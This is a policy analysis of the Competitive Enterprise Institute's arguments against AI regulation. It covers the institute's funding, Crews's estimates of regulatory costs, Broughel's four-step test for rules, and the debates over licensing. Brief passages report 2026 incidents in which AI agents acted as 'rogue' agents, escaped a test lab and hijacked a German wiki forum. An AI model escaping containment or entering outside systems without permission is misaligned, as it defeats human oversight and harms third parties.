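# The Competitive Enterprise Institute's Opposition to AI Regulation

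## The institute, its AI authors and its funding

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) is a libertarian think tank in Washington, DC, that campaigns for less government regulation of business. It covers subjects ranging from energy and banking to food, drugs and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. CEI's authors argue against AI licensing, which would require developers to get government approval before building or releasing an AI model. They also oppose creating a federal AI agency, and most of the AI laws that US states have passed or proposed.

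Fred L. Smith Jr., a political writer, started the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) in March 1984. According to CEI's own history, its first office was Smith and his wife Fran's kitchen, and ten years later it had 23 staff and a budget of $1.9 million. In the year to September 2025, CEI had revenue of $12.9 million, spending of $9.1 million and 53 employees, according to its latest tax filing, reproduced in Siviq's *Competitive Enterprise Institute*. Revenue rose 45 per cent that year. In 2019 it was $7.1 million, according to older filings in ProPublica's *Competitive Enterprise Institute*.

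The Competitive Enterprise Institute's mission, according to *Our Mission*, is to “reform America's unaccountable regulatory state”, which covers old and new industries alike. Its special concern with new industries comes from Smith. In *Why we need a regulatory budget*, CEI's Wayne Crews (2026) quotes Smith's view that the genius of the late nineteenth-century Progressives was to “preempt or push large sectors of the emerging future” into politics. Smith had in mind schools, medicine, infrastructure and the radio spectrum. If he was right, the important fight over any industry happens before it has a regulator.

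CEI was arguing that safety rules can kill people long before it wrote about AI. In 1986 it set up a project on this theory, called “Death by Regulation”. A year later it estimated that the Food and Drug Administration's delay in approving TPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, was causing about 30 deaths a day. In 1988 it sided with AIDS activists who wanted faster drug approvals, and in 1992 it won a federal appeals case over fuel-economy standards, having argued that they pushed manufacturers into building smaller and deadlier cars. This history matters for AI because CEI's authors came to the subject already believing that caution can harm people and that regulators tend not to count that harm.

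### Three authors, three reasons

CEI's main authors on AI make different arguments. James Broughel, an economist, would accept a safety rule that passed a test of evidence. Jessica Melugin, who directs the Center for Technology and Innovation, stresses competition with China. Her work on technology at CEI dates back to at least 2001, when the institute published a guide for Congress that she co-edited. Crews sees government power itself as the main danger. He was CEI's vice president for policy for many years and is now its Fred L. Smith Fellow. He already held that post when he gave his testimony to the House Budget Committee, *Removing the Burdens of Government Overreach* (Crews, 2023).

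These reasons can lead to different conclusions. Better evidence of danger could change Broughel's answer on a particular rule but would do much less to change Crews's. Competition with China is a reason to let American companies move fast, but a government could also take it as a reason to fund those companies, buy from them or own part of them. Crews lists federal partnerships in AI among the interventions whose costs nobody adds up. So one of the three often holds “CEI's position on AI” more firmly than the others do.

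### Ten Thousand Commandments

Crews is best placed to speak for CEI on regulation as a whole because he writes its annual survey of the subject. CEI issued the first edition in 1996, and *Ten Thousand Commandments, 2026* is the thirtieth-anniversary edition. Crews devotes most of it to counting the final and proposed rules in the *Federal Register* (the government's daily record of rules and notices), the *Register*'s pages, the rules agencies are preparing, and executive orders.

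In 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term, agencies issued 2,441 final rules, a quarter fewer than in 2024. The number that the government classes as significant fell by more than half, to 155. The *Federal Register* ran to 60,917 pages, down from a record 106,109 the year before. Crews cautions that a short rule can cost more than a long one, and that the page count normally drops when a new president freezes the previous one's work. The page count also measures new activity and is a poor guide to the stock of existing rules. The *Code of Federal Regulations*, which holds the rules in force, grew by 1.3 per cent in 2025.

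The survey's best-known figure is its estimate that federal regulation costs $2.153 trillion a year, or about 7 per cent of US economic output. Crews carries forward official estimates from the 1990s and early 2000s and adds newer official figures where they exist, most of them from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. He does not survey businesses or model the economy. He has used the following steps since the 2022 edition.

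| Step | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in the 2022 edition | | $1.927 trillion |
| Rules of 2020–2023 for which OMB reported a cost | +$77 billion | |
| Paperwork for independent agencies, at $35 an hour | +$32 billion | |
| Inflation adjustment to older economic costs (the remainder, by subtraction) | +$118 billion | $2.155 trillion |
| Further updating of the same economic costs | +$13 billion | $2.168 trillion |
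| Savings that the Trump administration reported for 2025 | −$15 billion | $2.153 trillion |

The last line comes from the administration's statement that its deregulation saved $212 billion in present value, meaning all future savings expressed as one sum today. Crews multiplies that sum by 7 per cent to get a yearly amount. Well over half of the $212 billion came from a single Treasury decision to stop requiring certain companies to report who owns them.

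CEI also publicises a “hidden tax” of $15,859 per household, which it calculates by dividing the total among 135.8 million households. This assumes that every dollar of cost reaches consumers.

Crews calls the total a “placeholder” and writes that regulatory costs “have not and cannot be truly calculated”. He argues that a rough figure is still worth publishing because the law requires OMB to report the aggregate cost of regulation, OMB has not done so for two decades, and the figure may shame Congress into enforcing the requirement. He also thinks his total is too low. The National Association of Manufacturers, a lobby group with a stake in the result, estimated the cost at $3.079 trillion for 2022.

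The main objection is to the age of the data. Two old categories, economic and environmental regulation, supply about 45 per cent of the total. Crews reports that critics think many old rules no longer cost anything, because technology has changed and businesses have adapted. A factory designed around a forty-year-old pollution limit, for example, may need no extra spending to meet it. Crews replies that the distortions from regulation compound over time, so the true cost has grown. He may be right about some rules, such as those that keep competitors out of a market, but he doesn't measure the compounding. His method also doesn't fit his reply very well, because raising an old estimate in line with inflation assumes that the real cost has stayed flat, which neither he nor his critics believe.

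The official estimates also include transfers, which are money that a rule moves from one group to another, as when customers pay more and a protected producer earns more. Transfers hurt whoever pays them, but they are not lost national output. OMB's 2002 report put the yearly cost of economic regulation at $487 billion, of which $337 billion was transfers and $150 billion was lost efficiency. Crews uses a lower baseline of $399 billion in 2013 dollars, but that is still about twice OMB's estimate of lost efficiency after adjusting for inflation, so a good part of his figure is probably transfers too.

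The $2.153 trillion total also doesn't subtract benefits. A rule that costs $1 billion and prevents $5 billion of damage adds $1 billion to it. Crews responds that people will never agree on the benefits of regulation, or on its costs. That is a fair reason to distrust official claims of net benefit, but an equally good reason not to rely on the total.

Both the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) and the White House cite the institute's estimate of the annual cost of regulation. CEI's *Regulations cost $2 trillion annually, but only Congress can fix the problem*, its news release for the 2026 edition, states that regulations cost the economy “at least” that much. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) cites an earlier edition for a “towering” annual total of $2.1 trillion. The White House citation is good evidence that CEI reaches policymakers, but the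 total is poor evidence about AI because it has no separate entry for AI rules and could not show whether any one of them was worth its cost.

Crews's counts also leave out what he calls “regulatory dark matter,” the control that the government exercises through guidance, funding or contracts rather than formal rules. He regards it as more important than the rules themselves. An agency can publish a memorandum that companies feel obliged to follow, or attach conditions to a subsidy. Either can change what a business does without the public notice and comment that a formal rule normally requires.

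The idea explains why Crews was unenthusiastic about 2025, when rulemaking collapsed. He told The Washington Times (2026) that Trump had shown "extraordinary restraint" in making rules but "grew government intervention" elsewhere. Politico's *Ethics, DeFi and memecoins, oh my* (2026) quotes his argument that regulation "does not necessarily disappear" when a president streamlines it and may take another form. Trump's 239 executive orders in 2025, about thirteen times the number for 2024, give Crews some countable evidence. But dark matter is by definition hard to count, and a theory in which fewer rules may mean hidden control is hard to disprove. The theory is most convincing when Crews can point to a particular contract or ownership stake, and his argument about government and AI depends on such cases.

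### Donors and independence

CEI is funded by donations and, like other US nonprofits of its type, does not have to name its donors. In 2019 *The New York Times* obtained the programme for a CEI gala, which gave a rare look at some of them. *Following the Money That Undermines Climate Science* (Friedman and Tabuchi, 2019) reported that Amazon had given $15,000 and that Google was also a sponsor. The story drew attention because both companies profess concern about climate change, while CEI disputes much of climate science. Google said that sponsorship did not mean endorsing CEI's “entire agenda”. Amazon said it expected the money to “help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests”.

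Google's support went back further. An April 2014 *Washington Post* article, reprinted in the NZ Herald, described “fellows” whom Google paid to work at CEI and other think tanks. An article on the site of Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group, names Google as the biggest donor at one of CEI's annual dinners, held in the years after the Federal Trade Commission began an antitrust investigation of the company in 2011. *Google Gave Huge Donations To Climate Change-Denying Think Tanks* (2019) reports that by October 2019 Google's transparency list included CEI among the groups to which it made “substantial” contributions, but that Google would not tell *The Guardian* how much it gave. People close to the company said in Mother Jones' *Google Has Made Some Generous Contributions to Climate Change Deniers* (2019) that Google gave the money to influence conservative lawmakers and help finance a deregulatory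 agenda.

Amazon's $15,000 was about 0.2 per cent of CEI's revenue that year, which is too little to buy much. Grantable's *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, a summary of tax filings, shows $24.2 million in grants from 75 grantmakers between 2021 and 2024, including $7.6 million from DonorsTrust and $5.5 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both are donor-advised funds, which means that a donor pays into the fund and recommends a recipient, and the grant appears in the public record under the fund's name. The public record therefore doesn't show who originally gave more than half of the recorded money. Some of it might come from technology companies or their founders, or none of it might. ExposedbyCMD, a site that investigates political funding, points out that DonorsTrust's senior director of programmes, Gregory Conko, used to be CEI's executive director.

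The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) says in its statement on research independence that it takes money from individuals, businesses and foundations that “share its values and policy priorities”, accepts none from government, and lets its policy experts direct the work. The statement does not name donors or describe any barrier between fundraising and research. CEI has a conflict-of-interest policy under which board members sign a disclosure statement and employees take possible conflicts to a supervisor. According to the tax filing that Siviq reproduces, CEI does not make the policy public.

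Technology companies' money does not seem to have changed CEI's position on antitrust, where the interest of Google and Amazon is plainest. CEI has opposed antitrust enforcement since at least 1986, before either company existed, when it launched a newsletter under the slogan “Busting Trustbusters”. It has kept that position under a Republican president. In the title of a March 2025 article that Crews cites, Melugin criticizes Trump's changes at the Federal Trade Commission as “No Reagan Revolution”. Crews's hostility to government partnerships is also an odd position for an AI company to fund if it hopes to win federal contracts.

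But funding can matter without changing anyone's mind, because a company can find a group that already agrees with it and pay for that group to hire more people and hold bigger dinners. CEI's revenue has grown by about 80 per cent since 2019, and the public record does not show how much of the growth came from companies with a stake in AI policy. The critics in the 2014 *Washington Post* article worried instead that groups funded by Google were keeping quiet on questions that could hurt its business. That is even harder to check, because tax filings don't show which papers a group decided not to write.

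## The test CEI sets for AI safety rules

Broughel's *Rules for Robots*, which CEI published in October 2023, is the institute's fullest account of when the government should regulate AI. Broughel expects some rules to be necessary where existing law falls short and there is a large market failure, meaning that voluntary exchange leaves people worse off than an achievable alternative would. He complains that people who call for AI laws rarely show that a problem exists or that their law would fix it. He sums this up as “Ready! Fire! Aim!”, a phrase he takes from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

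He proposes four steps for judging any rule:

1. Show that a problem exists.
2. Define the outcome that the rule should achieve.
3. List the alternative ways of achieving it.
4. Rank the alternatives.

Broughel takes these steps from an executive order that Bill Clinton signed in 1993 and from the White House budget office's 2003 guidance to agencies. He thinks agencies follow them inconsistently, and he wants Congress to follow them too. CEI has since recommended all four to the Congress elected in 2024, in *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of its legislative agenda. Melugin gave a shorter version in a Fox News opinion article: identify actual problems, face the trade-offs, and ask honestly whether the law would work.

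### Mandatory testing, step by step

One common proposal would require developers to test a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) before releasing it. Broughel uses mandatory testing of self-driving cars as an example, so it is fair to apply his steps to this proposal.

The regulator first identifies a market failure, proves that it is severe or systemic, and explains its cause. A plausible cause is that a developer doesn't bear the full cost when its model harms outsiders, so it tests less than they would want. In 2023 a regulator would have had little evidence of such harm from frontier models. By 26 September 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of “misaligned agent activity” linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries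 out tasks on its own. Broughel warns against building a case on a few isolated examples, but notices to more than 100 organisations are well beyond a few.

He also insists on finding the root cause, which is a problem for the proposal. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, mentions an agent that escaped its test lab. A check just before release would come too late to prevent such an escape, so the regulator would also need a rule about how developers contain models during training and testing.

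For the second step, Broughel wants goals to describe results in the world. Halving, within two years, the number of times agents enter outside systems without permission would be a better goal than "every model passes the test." The regulator would also have to set milestones and name the data it will use. At present, it would depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

Broughel's list of alternatives for self-driving cars is a useful guide to the third step. Besides mandatory testing, it includes doing nothing, an industry body that sets standards for its members, voluntary testing guidelines, maintenance schedules, minimum performance standards, liability law, and an incident database run by either government or industry. Most have an obvious AI equivalent. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) add that the government could require AI companies to buy oversight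 from private regulators. They argue that public regulators lack the technical knowledge to do the job and that self-regulation isn't accountable to voters.

Broughel offers three methods for the ranking. Cost-benefit analysis puts everything into dollars. Cost-effectiveness analysis finds the cheapest way to reach a set goal. Risk-risk analysis compares the dangers a rule reduces with those it creates. The table applies the first two methods to a pair of alternatives, using invented figures. It assumes 100 serious incidents a year, each costing outsiders $40 million.

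| | Mandatory testing | Incident database |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Incidents prevented | 30 | 10 |
| Harm avoided | $1.2 billion | $400 million |
| Net benefit | $200 million | $350 million |
| Cost per incident prevented | $33 million | $5 million |

The database does better on both measures. If the goal were to prevent at least 25 incidents, though, only testing would meet it. For a risk-risk comparison, suppose that testing delays a medical model, so that 40 patients die who would have lived, but prevents incidents that would have killed ten people. The rule would then cause more deaths than it prevented. Broughel also counts the indirect harm that expensive rules do to people's health by making them poorer.

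The ranking depends on which harms the regulator includes. If the regulator includes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and testing would catch it three times in ten, testing gains $3 billion a year in expected benefit and moves to the top. The database gains much less because it provides information about a disaster only after it happens.

Broughel's steps are sensible, and the example shows that they can improve a proposal. But they favour inaction over new rules, because he wants empirical evidence that each alternative would work, and nobody can have that for an untried rule. A regulator could partly solve this by trying a rule that expires unless the results are good. Broughel himself suggests expiry dates when he criticises licensing.

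### Eight scenarios from the Kyoto debate

Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, makes cost-benefit analysis difficult because avoiding it seems to justify almost any cost. Broughel therefore turns to a 1997 chapter by Fred Smith, CEI's founder, about the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Smith asked whether humans were warming the planet, whether the warming would do serious harm, and whether a treaty could stop it.

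Broughel asks the same questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of activities. He asks whether it is possible, how bad the risk is, and whether policy can achieve the desired outcome and at what cost. He then chooses between prevention (rules that block a harm in advance) and resilience (relying on wealth and markets to help society cope). His answers give eight scenarios.

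| Is AGI possible? | Risk | Can policy achieve the outcome? | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None from AGI | Does not arise | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | At high cost | Either |
| Yes | Existential | At low cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Moderate | At high cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | At low cost | Either |
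| Yes | Benign | No policy needed | Resilience |

Resilience comes out ahead in four scenarios, prevention in none, and four are undecided. Broughel concludes that resilience “should be the default” but adds that the best choice depends on the context.

The count doesn't support that conclusion. Prevention could not have won any of the four scenarios that resilience wins, because AGI poses no danger in two of them and no policy can work in the other two. Broughel leaves the answer open in every scenario where the danger is real and a policy could work. The score also depends on how he divides up the possibilities. If he had split “high cost” into “high” and “very high”, six scenarios would be undecided and resilience would win only four of ten.

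Broughel rates even a cheap policy that works against an existential risk as only a draw, because prevention can backfire. If responsible companies obey a pause, North Korea or a terrorist group might get ahead of them. This is a serious worry about real pauses, but a policy that backfires has not achieved the desired outcome, so it belongs in a row marked "no". A better defence of the draw is that resilience might achieve the same outcome at lower cost.

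That defence works better for storms than for extinction. Smith pointed out that hurricanes kill few people in Florida and many in Bangladesh, because Americans can afford warnings, cars and rebuilding. Wealth would help against many AI risks in the same way, but after extinction no one would be left to rebuild.

The larger problem is that counting treats every scenario as equally likely and equally important. Suppose AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being possible, a 10 per cent chance of being catastrophic if it is possible, and a 50 per cent chance of being controllable by policy if it is catastrophic. Multiplying these gives a 4 per cent chance that prevention is both needed and workable. A $100 billion policy that would avert a $10 trillion loss in that case is worth $400 billion on average, more than it costs. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand instead of 10 per cent,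 the same policy is worth only $4 billion, far less than it costs. The count favours resilience by four to nil in both cases.

The original method included this weighing. In autumn 1997, Smith told Congress in *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Energy and Environment* to estimate the likelihood and cost of ignoring a true alarm and of acting on a false one. He also wanted to compare the value of better information with the cost of waiting for it. Broughel mentions both kinds of mistake and agrees that policymakers must weigh the risks, but he bases his default on a table that leaves out the weights.

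### Pascal's mugging

Broughel's second argument against spending heavily on existential risk comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal is almost sure the promise is false, but the reward is so large that the bet seems worth taking. Broughel thinks some arguments for AI regulation work the same way: if extinction is bad enough, even the remotest chance of it can justify any expense.

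Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and its supporters claim it would cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, it would save eight lives on average. At $10 million a life, roughly what US agencies assume, those lives are worth $80 million, far less than the rule costs, so the rule fails. Its supporters could reverse that result by counting future generations. If extinction would also prevent ten quadrillion future lives, the same reduction in risk saves ten million lives on average. Those are worth $100 trillion, ten thousand times the rule's cost, so the rule passes. Broughel is right to reject this kind of argument, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change and an opponent could claim just as confidently that the rule makes extinction slightly more likely.

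Now suppose the risk is 5 per cent and the rule would cut it to 4.9 per cent. On average, it would save eight million people alive today, a benefit of $80 trillion without counting future people. If its supporters have exaggerated the effect a hundredfold, the benefit is still eighty times the cost. Adopting the rule is much closer to buying insurance than to being mugged, since homeowners insure against fires that are far less likely than 5 per cent.

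The objection survives only as a question about whether the rule works. If a rule is as likely to raise the risk by a tenth of a percentage point as to lower it by that much, its expected benefit is zero, however high the initial risk. Broughel's demand for evidence of effectiveness is therefore stronger than his appeal to Pascal. The appeal works only if the probability is tiny, and he never estimates it. He does accept that a danger may deserve “significant resources” if it holds up once people have asked for evidence.

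### The victims of precaution

The precautionary principle is the view that a possible serious harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. Broughel replies that restrictions can do harm too, so a government can't use the principle to decide which risk to take. In the 1980s, CEI made the same point about slow drug approvals.

His main example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to produce beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, which many people in poor countries don't get enough of. Broughel cites estimates that Europe's rules on genetically modified organisms delayed the rice by up to ten years, and writes that this led to the loss of “countless lives”. He gives no death toll, which would depend on how many people would have eaten the rice and how much of the delay the rules caused. But the example is a good one because the victims of a delay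 are easy to miss, since nobody can prove that the rice would have saved a particular child.

The same reasoning applies to AI that could find drugs or diagnose disease. It shows that caution can do harm, but not that this harm is always greater than the danger. Broughel agrees, and thinks strict oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He writes that legal restrictions on access to AI software would be reasonable if it would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

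Broughel gives this concession little space, but it is one of the better arguments for mandatory testing, which his steps treat as one option among many. A government that waited for a record of engineered epidemics would act too late, so he must be willing to accept a well-supported forecast instead. Somebody also has to find out whether a model can help make pathogens. The obvious way is to test it before release, particularly if the developer plans to let anyone download it, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

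### Is AGI possible, and would there be warning?

In 2023 Broughel wrote that it was unclear whether AGI was “even achievable”, and his first scenario depends on the possibility that it isn't. That possibility was already doubtful, because human brains are physical systems with general intelligence, and anyone who thinks that machines can never match them needs to name the obstacle. Three years of rapid progress have revealed none. People still disagree about when AGI will arrive, but there is now little reason to think that it never will.

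AI can also be dangerous without being general. The software in Broughel's pathogen example only needs to be good at biology. If AGI were impossible, the policy in his table would be resilience, but the policy in his text would be to restrict the software.

Broughel recommends waiting for AI risks to emerge and then dealing with them. He admits that waiting could fail when the risk is existential, but he presumes that “early signs of problems” would come before a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 partly support him. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, described the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems. By late September, OpenAI had paused training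 of its most capable models for the second time since July, as Parekh reported. So there were warnings, and a company acted on them at some sacrifice, which Broughel could fairly call private governance.

But some of the warnings were slow to become public. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two it rated "critical" that it had neither discovered nor disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Another incident became public only when Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Parekh quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes.

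A wait-and-see policy works only if someone can detect problems as they emerge. The incidents make a good case for compulsory reporting, which would be a modest step from the federal incident database on Broughel's list. They don't settle whether early signs would come soon enough to prevent a catastrophe, because nobody can infer from a series of small failures how long it will be before a large one. Smith could argue in 1997 that waiting a decade would make little difference to the climate, but nobody could sensibly assume that about AI.

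### Kyoto's target and CEI's climate record

Broughel ends his account of the Kyoto method by saying that the United States never joined the treaty but roughly met what would have been its target anyway. If that were true, it would be a good example of resilience achieving the same result as prevention.

It isn't true. The United States missed its target by about a billion tonnes a year. The target was a 7 per cent cut from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, covering six greenhouse gases, according to *Targets for the first commitment period*, a table from the UN's climate body, the UNFCCC. Emissions in those years averaged 8.9 per cent above the 1990 level, based on figures in the EPA's *Executive Summary* (2014) of its emissions inventory. After subtracting the carbon that forests and land absorbed, the average was still 7.6 per cent above. In 2012, the best of the five years, total emissions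 were 4.7 per cent above the 1990 level.

Broughel cites a blog post by the meteorologist Anthony Watts. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Meets Kyoto Emissions Targets Without Trying*, Watts relied on an official finding that carbon dioxide emissions from energy in 2012 were the lowest since 1994. That finding covers only one gas in one year and uses the wrong baseline year. John Kerry, then secretary of state and not an opponent of the treaty, made a similar claim in 2013, and Grist carried the Associated Press's correction.

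A weaker version of Broughel's point, that markets can reduce emissions without a treaty, is true. U.S. emissions peaked in 2007 at 15.3 per cent above the 1990 level and by 2023 were 5.2 per cent below it, according to the EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks*. Cheap natural gas, which displaced coal, was one reason for the drop in 2012. But emissions did not fall to Kyoto's target of 7 per cent below the 1990 level by its deadline. From 2019 to 2023, they were more than 7 per cent below that level only in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home.

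CEI's critics often bring up its climate record. The 2019 articles about its donors, for instance, treated its climate views as an embarrassment for Google and Amazon. Critics of its AI work can make a stronger argument, because CEI has already applied this method to a disputed global risk and got the science wrong. Smith told Congress it was “highly likely” that humans were not significantly affecting the climate, and suggested that warmer weather might be better. In CEI's *Testimony on Why Kyoto Is Not an Insurance Policy*, another CEI witness stressed that no experimental or empirical evidence had validated the theory of catastrophic warming, and Broughel asks for the same kind of proof about AI.

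The best reply is that Smith's method was sounder than the numbers he put into it. He separated the science from the question of whether a treaty would work, and was more perceptive about the treaty. He predicted that most of the growth in emissions would come from developing countries, which had no targets under Kyoto, and it did. Broughel is also a different author, and he acknowledges that scientists now agree the planet is warming. Finally, climate scientists in 1997 had decades of measurements to argue about, while forecasts of an AI catastrophe rest much more on theory.

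So Smith's beliefs about the climate are no reason to reject Broughel's four steps. But the steps leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them, especially when the evidence is thin. Smith used that freedom to call the answer that required no regulation “highly likely”. Broughel used it to make resilience the default without estimating any probabilities, and he accepted a convenient claim about Kyoto that official data had already contradicted.

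## Licensing, a federal AI agency and government partnership with AI companies

Much of the American push for AI licensing came from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency to license the most capable AI systems. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* reports that speakers at the hearing suggested modelling it on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Broughel replied that any plan to make firms ask the government for a “permission slip” deserves “extreme skepticism”. He suspected the main aim might be to suppress competition from open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download and change.

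### Who gains from a licence

Broughel expects licensing to protect the companies it is supposed to control. Large firms could afford to get approval more easily than small ones, and would then gain influence over the agency, a problem called regulatory capture. Open-source developers would drop out because they couldn't afford to comply, and the public would get less competition and little extra safety.

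Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar point about cost in 2018, when he said that a larger company “inherently just has the resources” to follow more rules, a remark that Reason recalled in June 2026. But the effect depends on who needs a licence. If a licence requires $5 million in testing and legal work, that is 1 per cent of a $500 million training run but half the budget of a $10 million project. A law could exempt the smaller project. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, set its threshold at $100 million in training costs, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A threshold like that would fall hardest on a well-funded challenger about to cross it, which is also the competitor that established firms most want to stop.

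Capture is harder to prevent. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalls that broadcast licences originally came with expectations of fairness and diversity, which the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop. Licence holders turned their protected position into wealth and then into political power. Two radio stations can't share a frequency, so the government has to turn some applicants away, whereas it could license every AI developer that met a safety standard. Even so, a few companies dominate frontier AI and employ many of the people who understand it, so a regulator would depend on them for advice.

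Broughel is probably right that licensing would hurt open-source developers, but supporters of licensing want to stop some open releases because nobody can undo them. A better objection is that licensing might not work. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* notes that the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If the cost of training dangerous models falls similarly, licensing would stop few developers except law-abiding ones. It could still delay the spread of a new capability while hospitals, banks and governments prepare, but the delay might be short because developers now copy one another so quickly.

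Broughel bases his claim that licensing does little for safety on evidence from occupational licensing, the rules that decide who may work in trades such as hairdressing. He cites a 2015 federal report for its effect on entry into these trades and a Mercatus Center paper as evidence that its benefits are small. The Boston Fed's *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* found that fees and minimum requirements for age and education drive the effect on entry, and describes the evidence of benefits to consumers as mixed.

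This is good evidence that licences keep people out of jobs, but it has little bearing on frontier models. A hairdresser's customer can see a bad haircut and go elsewhere next time. But if an AI agent breaks into a bank's computers, it harms the bank's customers, who never chose the agent's developer. Even critics of occupational licensing make exceptions for dangerous work. Reason's *Occupational Licensing Doesn't Mean Higher Quality Services* accepts that licences might make sense for doctors and pharmacists.

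Aircraft certification and drug approval are closer comparisons to AI licensing than the licensing of hairdressers. Commercial flying became extremely safe under mandatory certification, while slow drug approval can kill patients, as CEI has argued since the 1980s. CEI could make a stronger case against AI licensing by drawing on its work on the FDA.

### The case for approval in advance

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that frontier models are unusually hard to regulate after release. Developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do, and users keep finding ways around its safeguards. Models can also spread beyond their intended users. In 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, but within a week people had posted it on several websites, and a fine imposed afterwards would not have reversed that.

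The paper therefore considers requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. A developer might have to protect the model from theft, assess the risks before a training run and keep a register of incidents. US law has precedents for regulating development. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. The escape of an AI agent from its test lab in 2026 also supports the case for regulating development.

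Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge many of the risks Broughel fears, including that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, give governments a tool to abuse, and lead to regulatory capture. Their safeguards include independent experts, a waiting period before regulators can work for the companies they oversaw, and subsidies to help small firms comply. Critics can fairly note that several of the paper's contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

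Anderljung and colleagues and Broughel were closer on licensing in 2023 than they may appear. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing could be excessive for the models of the time, and would make sense only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. Broughel lists strict licensing among the measures an existential risk might justify. The two sides disagree mainly about how much evidence the government needs before it acts. The incidents of 2026 have strengthened the evidence of a problem, but there is still no direct evidence that licensing frontier models would solve it.

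A government could start with registration, which Broughel himself ranks as less burdensome than licensing. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses registers for frontier models and autonomous agents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually seek approval. CEI could reasonably worry that each stage would make the next easier to pass, but the early stages would also produce the evidence that Broughel says is missing.

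### Existing law, Biden's order and Europe

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) wants the government to rely on existing laws and agencies. In its January 2025 agenda, it told Congress to reject licensing and other mandatory approval, keep existing rules up to date, and avoid creating a "Department of AI". It also opposed an international AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), arguing that it would undermine US sovereignty. Broughel objected on the more practical ground that the IAEA has struggled with Iran and North Korea.

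Existing law covers many harms involving AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and a court can hold a careless company liable. But these laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and no existing agency has the job of checking how a developer contains a model during testing.

Wheeler agrees with CEI about licences but still wants a new agency to set standards for the effects of AI, much as the FCC limits radio interference from any device without telling the manufacturer how to design it. Broughel also prefers rules about outcomes, but someone has to measure them. Crews objects that federal agencies lack expertise. That may be true, but an agency without experts has to rely more on the companies it oversees, which makes regulatory capture more likely.

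CEI writers also objected to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The title of Melugin's article about it said the order “Puts Too Much Faith in Regulators”. But the order did not create a licensing system, and Wheeler cites it as proof that the government can require developers to have testers probe their models for dangers without requiring a license. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the order imposed only two main categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies. Trump repealed the order when he returned to office.

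Broughel criticised a 2023 draft of the EU AI Act. He warned that it might force open-source developers to get licences, and that a duty to summarise copyrighted training material could prove unworkable and drive leading companies out of Europe. The final Act kept a duty to summarise training data but did not introduce general licensing for open-source models. The leading American developers kept selling in Europe after the duty took effect in August 2025. Broughel's more dramatic predictions have not come true, though the Act may still be too expensive.

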